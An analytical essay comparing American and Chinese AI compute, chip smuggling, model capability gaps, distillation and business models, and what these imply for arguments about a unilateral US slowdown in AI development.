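Anthropic's 2028 scenarios cite an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product roadmaps, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei does not publish its output, but one can roughly estimate what 4% would amount to. The world's stock of AI compute grew from just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January to about 20 million in May, according to figures from The Decoder and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026). At that pace, all manufacturers together add 12 to 15 million a year, and sales are accelerating. If Nvidia sells 10 to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026, Huawei's 4% would be 400,000 to 800,000.

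Huawei's output is tiny next to Nvidia's but substantial for China, equal to 20% to 40% of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents the country had at the end of 2025. The 4% figure is at least plausible, but it compares Huawei with Nvidia, so it is the wrong measure of how much Huawei matters to China.

The forecast for 2027 is less certain. For the share to halve, Huawei's output would have to stay flat while Nvidia's doubled, for example, or grow by 50% while Nvidia's tripled. A memory shortage might well keep Huawei's output flat for a year. But a forecast based on roadmaps would not account for a Chinese memory maker solving its production problems early, which Huawei has strong reason to push for.

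The claim also doesn't measure the gap between the two countries. It leaves out other Chinese chip designers, as well as Google's and Amazon's own chips. It relies on peak speed, which favors Huawei because slower memory and less mature software leave more of its chips' peak speed unused. Most important, much of the compute that Chinese companies use comes from foreign chips.

### Smuggled chips

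Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. It thinks the median would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. If the estimate of 1.3 million H100-equivalents that were not smuggled is about right, smuggling could account for anywhere from 18% to 55% of the total.

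Customs records offer a partial check on the median estimate of smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 107,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of the median. Either most smuggled chips took other routes or the median is too high. Other routes do exist. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, though some of those servers may also be part of the Malaysian gap. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also alleges that some of Nvidia's licence requests relied on possible smuggling fronts.

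Smuggling is probably more profitable now than it was then. EconoTimes reports that in late October a Chinese seller's quote for a server with eight H200s was roughly triple its level a year earlier. Buyers may not have paid that price, but such a steep rise suggests that they are short of chips and that smugglers stand to make a lot of money.

### Rented capacity abroad

Rented compute is the hardest to estimate, because cloud companies do not publish who their Chinese customers are or how much they use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure, almost half the world's stock, is what American cloud companies own minus what American AI laboratories rent. Other customers use much of that remainder, so the figure is best read as a ceiling.

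Even the lower figure would matter, because rented data centres can have the newest chips in large, well-connected clusters. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. For training frontier models, 100,000 recent Nvidia chips in one place are more useful than the same nominal compute spread over a dozen Chinese cities.

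The November rule could reduce this source more than any other. The size of the reduction depends on which licences BIS grants before the February deadline and whether operators comply. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements are contestable. An operator that carries on without a licence faces "future export restrictions", which would hurt a company that needs new American chips every year but might matter little to one that has finished building.

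### Each country's share of world compute

American companies own roughly five to eight times as much AI compute as China does. The low end comes from Epoch AI's ownership data, in which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the compute tracked at the end of 2025, while China's 2 million H100-equivalents were about 13% of the 15 million worldwide. The high end comes from the study of cloud rentals, in which the main American cloud companies have 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. Older estimates are similar. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the United States about 70% of the world total and China about 15%.

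These shares depend on whether one counts the compute in a country, the compute its companies own or the compute they use. If ByteDance trains on a cluster in Malaysia that it rents from an American cloud company, the cluster counts as American by ownership and Chinese by use. ChinaTalk includes Western cloud services, which may explain part of the gap between its total of 2.7 million and Epoch AI's total of about 2 million. With those services included, China's share of the world's compute by use is about 13% or 14%.

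Chinese statistics give a lower total than Epoch AI's. Tao reports an official figure of 788 exaflops (788 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) in June 2025 and a forecast of 1,037 by the end of that year. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per H100, the forecast equals about 1 million H100-equivalents. Owners of smuggled chips have a reason not to report them, and adding the median smuggling estimate brings the total to 1.7 million, much closer to Epoch AI's.

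A national total matters less than the amount one developer can use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, nearly as much as all of China. It used about half of that for research and training, and the rest to run its products. Beijing would have had to put every chip in the country into one project to have about as much compute as OpenAI. In practice, China's chips are of several incompatible kinds and are split among Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and many public data centres.

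### Electricity and data centres

China trails the United States in chips but generates more than twice as much electricity, well over 1,100 gigawatts on average, and is adding capacity quickly. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents used 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. If the 2.7 million available to Chinese companies were all in China and needed 2 kilowatts each, to allow for less efficient domestic chips, they would draw 5.4 gigawatts, about half a percent of the country's average output. At OpenAI's rate, the American cloud companies' 16 million H100-equivalents would need about 18 gigawatts, between 3% and 4% of American output, though some of those chips are abroad.

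Local grids matter more than national averages, and a developer in Virginia or Texas may wait years to connect. *US vs China*, an unsigned online dashboard that draws on the International Energy Agency and other energy analysts, concludes that power limits American expansion in a way it does not limit China's. That seems right, although the dashboard's compute comparison covers only 10% to 20% of the world's clusters.

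Cheap electricity does not make up for expensive chips, however. An H100-equivalent that draws 1.1 kilowatts all year uses about 9,800 kilowatt-hours, which cost $780 at 8 cents each. If a Chinese company paid half as much, it would save less than $2,000 over five years on a chip that cost it $65,000. Plentiful power helps China mainly by letting it run inefficient chips in large numbers and install new ones as soon as they arrive. If the chip shortage ended, Chinese companies could probably put new chips to use faster than American companies.

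### From a budget to H100-equivalents

ByteDance's December 2025 plan set aside about RMB 85 billion for AI processors in 2026. At the university's price of RMB 437,350 per chip, that would buy about 194,000 H200s, each counted as one H100-equivalent.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, a domestic chip, has a peak speed of about 0.8 H100-equivalents. Huawei publishes no price, but at an assumed RMB 200,000 each, the budget buys 425,000 chips, or 340,000 H100-equivalents. An American company with the same money, about $12.7 billion, could buy about 282,000 B300s at an assumed $45,000 each. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 705,000 H100-equivalents.

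| What RMB 85 billion buys | Price per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Cost per H100-equivalent | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 in China | RMB 437,350 | 1 | $65,000 | 194,000 |
| Ascend 910C in China | RMB 200,000 (assumed) | 0.8 | $37,000 | 340,000 |
| B300 in the US | $45,000 (assumed) | 2.5 | $18,000 | 705,000 |

The Huawei chip offers more peak speed for the money than the H200. But it is a worse buy if slow memory and awkward software reduce its useful output to less than 57% of what an H200 achieves for the same peak speed. The H200 price used here is probably too high for ByteDance, which would get a better deal than a university buying two cards. At half that price, ByteDance's budget would buy 389,000 H200s.

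The bigger problem is that ByteDance cannot buy these quantities. If it was one of the companies that obtained about 10,000 H200s, they would have cost RMB 4.4 billion at the university's price, or 5% of the budget. If the 4% claim is right, the Huawei chips equivalent to 340,000 H100s would be between two-fifths and five-sixths of Huawei's output for 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and the operators of the state's data centres also want those chips.

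If the four big companies together spend half of their estimated $97 billion to $145 billion on chips, they could afford 1.3 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the assumed Huawei price. At the midpoint of its implied range, Huawei would supply less than half of that. Smugglers and other Chinese chip designers fill some of the gap, and the rest of the money goes into higher prices, advance payments and orders that arrive late.

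The second premise of the China objection, that investment buys compute, is therefore much weaker for China than for other countries. American hyperscalers spend 4.5 to 7.3 times as much as China, and on the assumptions above each of their dollars buys about twice as much compute as a dollar spent on Huawei chips. They would then be buying 9 to 15 times as much new compute as China, a wider gap than the present one in total stock. A study that Anthropic cites estimates an American advantage of about 11 times if Washington tightened China's access to American compute. Renting compute abroad narrows the gap because it gives Chinese companies newer chips at prices closer to what others pay.

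### What could change the ratio quickly

Beijing could increase China's compute fastest by letting in the Hong Kong chips. If there really are 600,000, they would add between 22% and 30% within months, because the mainland has enough electricity to run them. Chinese customs figures would show the imports, and the price of an H200 in China would drop. Nvidia's revenue might not rise if the company has already booked the sales.

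Washington could also loosen its rules. If it approved all 3.4 million chips that companies have asked to sell, and Beijing accepted them, China's compute would more than double. Allowing B300 sales would add even more compute per chip, and the change would probably be easy to see because BIS would have to raise the performance limits in a published rule. Approving more sales under the existing limits would be harder to spot because licence records are normally confidential. The public knows about the 879,000 approvals only because a committee chairman chose to disclose them.

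A manufacturing advance would take longer but would add compute every year. If Huawei doubled its annual output from 600,000 H100-equivalents to 1.2 million, it would add as much compute each year as the Hong Kong stockpile would add once. A breakthrough is most likely in memory, because more memory would let Huawei finish processors that Chinese factories can already make. The first solid evidence would be Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory inside chips that customers have bought, followed by shorter delivery times and falling prices. A new chip with an impressive peak speed would prove little until Huawei delivered it in volume. A working Chinese EUV machine would matter more in the long run, but engineers usually need years after that to build a factory that produces good chips cheaply.

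## How strong Chinese models are and how they are sold

Chinese companies use 13% or 14% of the world's AI compute, yet their best public models are only about four to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap would be much wider if capability depended only on compute, so the third premise of the China objection, that more compute produces more capable models, needs qualifying.

### What public rankings miss

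The American lead looks smallest in the AI Index. Wilkins reports in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race* that the index put the top American model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people give two unnamed models the same request and vote for the better answer. Winning votes raises a model's rating, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. If the ratings were around 1,500, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would shrink to 1.6%, but voters would prefer the American model just as often.

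Voters can also judge only what they can check. Most people can tell whether a web page looks good, but very few can check an answer in research mathematics. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, came first in Arena's ranking for front-end code (the visible part of a website), with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it scored about 39%, while some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder.

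Kimi K3's launch nevertheless persuaded some observers that China had caught up with the US in AI. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce notes in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks and none tested hacking, long documents or serious mathematics. Chinese models had caught up in some kinds of coding, which is commercially important, but not in every area.

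Other percentage estimates of the gap also don't show how long it would take to close. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

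### The gap in months

Estimates of the gap in months usually measure how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The result depends on the tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index, which many companies consult. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates one general capability, *C*, for each model. Every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and a model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A few extra points on an easy benchmark therefore count for less than progress on a hard one.

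Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Several newer estimates cover particular models or skills. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, relays a study of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Tom's Hardware, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, covers a Mozilla report on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch AI's method to hacking in November.

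| Estimate (2026) | Chinese models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General tests, April (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| Narrow hacking tasks, July (Clark) | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Artificial Analysis index, July (scaling01) | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, July (scaling01) | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Mozilla report, September (Tom's Hardware) | Open-weight models | 4 |
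| Hacking index, November (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Apart from the Artificial Analysis figure, the estimates agree fairly well, but a gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in what the models can do. In a joint test reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the American models completed 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

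If American models improve faster than Chinese ones, China will need more than five months to reach the current American level, even if its models are now five months behind. scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after its release to selected partners in April 2026, with a likely range of about nine to fourteen months. The trend for Moonshot's models gives eight and a half months. These figures are extrapolated from a handful of models, but they are more useful for assessing a slowdown than the five-month lag because they estimate how long China would take to reach a level that the United States has already reached.

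### Models the public has not seen

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public didn't get a model of similar strength, Fable 5, until June. For those three and a half months, public rankings understated what Anthropic's researchers had available. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but they probably hold them for less time. scaling01 thinks longer safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the true gap.

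Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.AI (also called Zhipu), said at a conference in Beijing in January that the gap between Chinese and American models "may in fact be widening". His reason was that American companies had many models they had not released, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Speakers there put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at under 20%. Z.AI had gone public that week, so Tang had no obvious reason to play down the company, although such warnings can also help win state support.

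The evidence since then is mixed. By scaling01's figures, Anthropic is improving by 25 points a year on the Epoch index if Mythos Preview is counted and 18 if it is not, compared with 16 for Z.AI and 14 for Moonshot, which supports Tang. However, the British institute found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Barry's figure for November shows no further narrowing, though it comes from a different index. In the first half of 2026, the gap between public models probably narrowed, but the gap between the companies' best internal models, which only the companies could check, may have widened.

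### How Chinese developers keep up with less compute

Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

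The sixfold annual efficiency gain allows a rough estimate of how much Chinese developers must gain from other sources. Suppose two developers know the same methods, but one has ten times as much compute. The other could match the leader's present model after log 10 / log 6 years, or about 15 months. The average Chinese lag is seven months, in which time efficiency improves by a factor of 6^(7/12), or about 2.8. Other sources must then supply the remaining factor of about 3.5. If the leader's training compute also triples every year, seven months of progress amounts to a factor of 5.4, and the remaining factor falls to just under two.

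Chinese engineers have developed some techniques of their own. Brookings credits them with work on mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, and on sparse attention, in which the model compares a word with selected earlier words instead of all of them. Moonshot has also trained a model to work with 4-bit numbers, which take up a quarter of the memory of 16-bit numbers. American companies now use some techniques that Chinese laboratories pioneered, as mtslive notes in *America First*.

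That last fact is also why such inventions don't close the gap. If both sides adopt an improvement, the side with ten times the compute is still ten times ahead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also casts doubt on the idea that developers with little compute invent faster, since they have to test ideas in experiments, and experiments use more compute than final training runs. OpenAI developed reasoning models, and Google developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

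Followers gain more from diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from the leader to those behind. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version used a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Knowing that something works saves a follower many failed experiments, but Z.AI and MiniMax, another listed Chinese developer, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Even a perfect copy requires a new training run. This may take three months, during which the leader keeps advancing.

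Distillation favours followers most clearly, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. In strict distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next word, which requires access to the teacher's inner workings. American companies complain about a cruder form, in which a developer opens many accounts with a rival, collects its model's answers and trains on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this.

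DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model by using R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% and 33.8% on the same tests. Distillation therefore seems to transfer a narrow skill more easily than broad knowledge. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes compute go several times further, though not ten times. That roughly matches the factor left unexplained above.

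Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who partly blames better American safeguards against distillation. This is the most direct sign so far that a leading Chinese developer depends on its rivals' models, but it rests on one anonymous source, and a company that misses a deadline has an incentive to blame someone else. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design made it as good as models three or four times the size.

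Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder says the poor hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 support the charge. They might, because safeguards on American models block many answers about hacking, which leaves less to copy. But a company that trained its model mainly for coding, where the customers are, would get similar results without distillation.

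Compute still matters a great deal. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses the compute it rents abroad. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation. Nobody has measured the two parts well. The paper singles out distillation because it may contribute a lot and be fairly easy to stop.

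### Revenue, prices and free models

Chinese companies earn much less from AI than they spend on it. Alibaba has the clearest business, renting out servers and selling access to its models. Its cloud revenue in the June quarter was RMB 48.4 billion (about $7.2 billion), up 45% from a year earlier, according to NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2*. Cloud profit before interest, tax and amortisation was RMB 5.6 billion, equal to 8% of the whole company's capital spending that quarter. Tencent uses much of its compute inside WeChat, where AI may improve advertising or keep users longer but brings in little revenue that is reported separately. ByteDance sells compute and models through its cloud division, Volcano Engine.

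It is hard to make money from AI in China's domestic market. *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs estimates that China's large cloud companies earn 90% to 95% of their revenue at home and that few people pay for the leading chatbots. Competition also keeps prices low. Consumer assistants such as ByteDance's Doubao therefore use a lot of computing power but bring in little direct income. Doubao also runs on a phone that ByteDance made with ZTE, where it can order food or book tickets by operating other companies' apps. The phone has had trouble getting access to major apps, including WeChat, whose owner does not want to help a competitor.

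Z.AI shows how the specialist developers fund themselves. Investors, much more than customers, determine how large a model it can afford to train. According to CAISI, its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025, while its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January to $65 billion in July. If revenue kept doubling, it would take until about 2031 to reach a tenth of that value. Z.AI could raise $650 million, about six times its 2025 revenue, by selling new shares worth 1% of the company at the July price. Its sales are far below those of the American leaders. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August.

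Chinese developers compete abroad mainly on price. Their models cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as comparable American ones on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Kimi K3, however, cost only 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Chinese models also tend to use more tokens to reach an answer. A model priced 40% lower per token would cost 20% more to use if it needed twice as many tokens.

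Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for free and hope to sell support and cloud services around them. The strategy has won many users. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and Airbnb's chief executive has said the company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, according to Brookings. Cloutier and colleagues think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic rich. Open weights also help a company that is short of chips, because customers can run the model on someone else's chips. If an American cloud company runs Kimi for its clients, Moonshot gains users without supplying any compute, but loses most of the revenue.

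That loss may be why companies are wavering on the policy. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary, and Epoch AI saw Alibaba moving the same way. Moonshot then announced open weights for its largest model yet, and Baidu had earlier switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success. Companies seem to open their models when they need attention but keep them proprietary when they have something to sell.

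### How much compute serves users

No Chinese company publishes how it divides its compute between users and research. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January that daily demand took up "the vast majority" of its compute, eWeek reports. If that means 70% to 85%, and the same share applies to all 2.7 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies can use, 405,000 to 810,000 would be left for training and research. OpenAI alone had about 850,000 for those purposes in 2025. The estimate is crude because DeepSeek and Moonshot serve fewer people than Alibaba and probably spend a larger share on research, and because some of the country's chips are used to rank videos rather than to train or run language models.

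Even at the lower figure, if half the compute went to final training runs, Chinese developers could carry out six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, each on 32,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. By Kaplan's account, 10²⁶ FLOP is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. The estimate of six runs assumes that each developer has its share in one well-connected cluster, and often they don't. Still, Chinese companies have enough compute for individual frontier-sized runs. They are much shorter of compute for the experiments before a run and for serving users afterwards, which helps explain why they are close behind but not in the lead.

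### Adoption or superintelligence

Brookings argues that China is running different AI races from the United States. Its developers compete on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into cars, robots and factories. They talk less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. State policy supports this approach through AI Plus and a five-year plan that makes robotics a target industry. Beijing's reluctance to let in Nvidia chips is also consistent with it. A government that thought superintelligence was a few years away would be unlikely to leave hundreds of thousands of these chips in Hong Kong warehouses, but it might do so if it expected a longer race and wanted to build its own chip industry first.

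Anthropic sees one race, in which Chinese laboratories want to reach the frontier and lack only the compute. The company has an obvious interest in this view, because it competes with those laboratories and wants tighter export controls. But Brookings names two exceptions to its own account: DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who both talk about AGI. They run two of the most important Chinese developers. Alibaba also has one of the country's largest AI budgets, which it can fund from online shopping and new shares without relying on AI revenue.

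The two accounts are partly compatible. A Qwen model that answers shoppers' questions can also help engineers write the code for its successor, and servers that a company bought to serve customers can train models at night. Priorities could therefore change quickly, and a past preference for adoption is little assurance about the future. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and formerly of OpenAI, thinks a Chinese company could lead the world in AI in three to five years. He also told the January conference that China still lacked "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm".

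How companies ration scarce compute would be better evidence of their priorities than speeches. If Alibaba limited free use of its chatbot to protect a large training run, that would suggest that it puts frontier development ahead of adoption. Lin's remark suggests the opposite, though he described users' demands as a constraint rather than a goal. If a laboratory stopped selling its best model and kept it for AI research, that would also suggest that it prioritizes the frontier, since a company that mainly wanted adoption would have no reason to do so.

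The kind of data centres the state builds could show more clearly whether China is prioritising AI adoption or frontier development. Lee writes that Beijing is reportedly considering a plan to spend about RMB 2 trillion over five years on a national network of AI data centres. That would be roughly $60 billion a year, twice the high-end allowance for spending by the state and smaller companies in 2026. Many medium-sized centres near factories and cities would suit AI adoption. A few sites with hundreds of thousands of linked chips each, reserved for one or two developers, would make sense only for training frontier models or running AI research on a very large scale.

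## Whether Chinese spending strengthens or weakens the case for a slowdown

Opponents of a slowdown can point out that Chinese companies spend more than $100 billion a year on AI, and supporters can reply that American companies spend several times as much. Most of the six arguments connecting Chinese investment with a slowdown depend on how long the American lead would last if American companies held back.

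### How long a lead would last

If both countries normally advance at the same speed and the follower learns nothing from the leader, a six-month lead lasts six months when the leader halts and twelve months when it slows to half speed.

A faster or slower follower changes this. Let *L* be the lead in months, *f* the follower's speed and *r* the leader's, with both speeds measured as fractions of the leader's full speed. The follower catches up after *L* / (*f* − *r*) months, or never if it is no faster than the slowed leader. For a six-month lead, the results are:

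| Follower's speed | Leader halts | Leader at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's full speed | 12 months | never |
| Three-quarters | 8 months | 24 months |
| Equal | 6 months | 12 months |
| One and a half times | 4 months | 6 months |

How long a lead lasts depends much more on the follower's speed under a half-speed slowdown than under a halt, and nobody knows China's speed well. By scaling01's figures, Z.AI improves at 64% of Anthropic's speed with Mythos Preview included and at 89% without it. If Anthropic had a six-month lead and halted, Z.AI would catch up in about nine months at the lower speed and seven at the higher. If Anthropic slowed to half speed instead, Z.AI would catch up in about 43 months at the lower speed and 15 at the higher.

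Doubling the size of the lead doubles every figure in the table. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

### Slowing alone could cost the United States its lead

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Amodei takes a milder position, that the United States can slow down by no more than its lead. Both positions assume that Chinese developers have enough money and chips to keep advancing while American companies hold back.

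Some advocates have exaggerated China's AI spending. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a military contractor, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have meant a narrower category, but US capital expenditure on AI is several times China's.

The argument still holds after this correction, because a follower can catch a leader that has stopped without matching its budget. Chinese developers already have enough compute for several training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. With a smaller budget they take longer, eight or twelve months instead of six in the table above. The United States would very probably lose its lead if it halted for three years while China carried on.

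Many forms of restraint would use up far less than the whole American lead. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Ordinary safety rules would reduce the lead even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of the testing and disclosure rules in recent American bills at 1% to 2% of the cost of a training run. An American company that could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

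The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to become dominant. This would work only if Washington noticed in time, and Chinese companies have models that outsiders haven't seen. A large training run can also take three months. If the United States halted with a six-month lead and China advanced at full speed, the United States would have to start a new run after three months to have a better model ready when China caught up. A unilateral halt would therefore be shorter than the lead.

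### The United States may have enough compute to slow down alone

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that a lead of a few months understates the American advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and this advantage matters more as AI improves. When AI systems do the research, more chips mean more researchers and more simultaneous experiments. They also mean more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the military. On this view, pacing might slow the United States little or not at all overall. Astral Codex Ten likewise equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years.

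But a slowdown works by keeping compute away from capability research, so total compute is of little use for predicting what would happen during one. If the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, the AI Futures Project's proposed split would let American companies spend 5% of theirs, or 0.45 units, on improving capabilities, not counting whatever their safety research contributes. If Chinese companies keep 15% to 30% of their compute for training and research, as the remark by Alibaba's Lin Junyang suggests, they would have 0.15 to 0.3 units, and American companies would still be ahead. If China moved half its compute into research, it would have 0.5 units, slightly more than the American companies.

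The remaining American compute would be a reserve that the government could release if China came too close. This reserve probably makes a limited slowdown safer than the gap in months suggests. However, a sudden release would produce the rapid advance that supporters of a slowdown want to avoid, at a time when both governments were alarmed.

Parrack considers three ways the compute argument could fail: China might pool its compute when the United States could not, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling would make a large difference, because if five American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have 1.8, less than twice as much as a single Chinese project with all of China's compute. But Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute.

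The more serious danger is that export controls fail. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips, the United States would add only about twice as much. These projections predate the H200 exception, and Beijing has so far kept most of those chips out. Even so, the projections show that the case for a unilateral US slowdown relies on a policy that either government could change within months.

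### A slower United States might slow China too

*America First*, by mtslive, argues that if Chinese companies advance mainly by copying American models, limits on American models would slow progress everywhere and nobody would need a treaty. The post calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. These estimates imply that China would advance at one-third to two-thirds of full American speed if it had no new American work to draw on.

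The catch-up formula can include this effect. Suppose China now advances as fast as the United States, a share *h* of Chinese progress is homegrown, and the rest is proportional to American speed. China's speed is then *h* + (1 − *h*)*r*, and the catch-up time becomes *L* / (*h*(1 − *r*)). If half of Chinese progress is homegrown, a six-month lead lasts twelve months when the United States halts and twenty-four when it goes at half speed, both twice as long as in the simple case.

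This is probably too optimistic, because not everything China gets from the United States depends on how fast American AI development moves. tilmanr and Schaeffer list smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers, purchased training environments (practice tasks where a model learns by trial and error), and the use of American models as research tools. Smuggled chips, for example, would run just as fast during an American slowdown.

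If American companies halted, a Chinese developer six months behind could still distill the models they had already released and use published methods. Copying would therefore help China catch up almost as much as before, but would help much less once it had caught up. This makes the AI Futures Project's argument a stronger reason to doubt that China would pull far ahead than to doubt that it would catch up.

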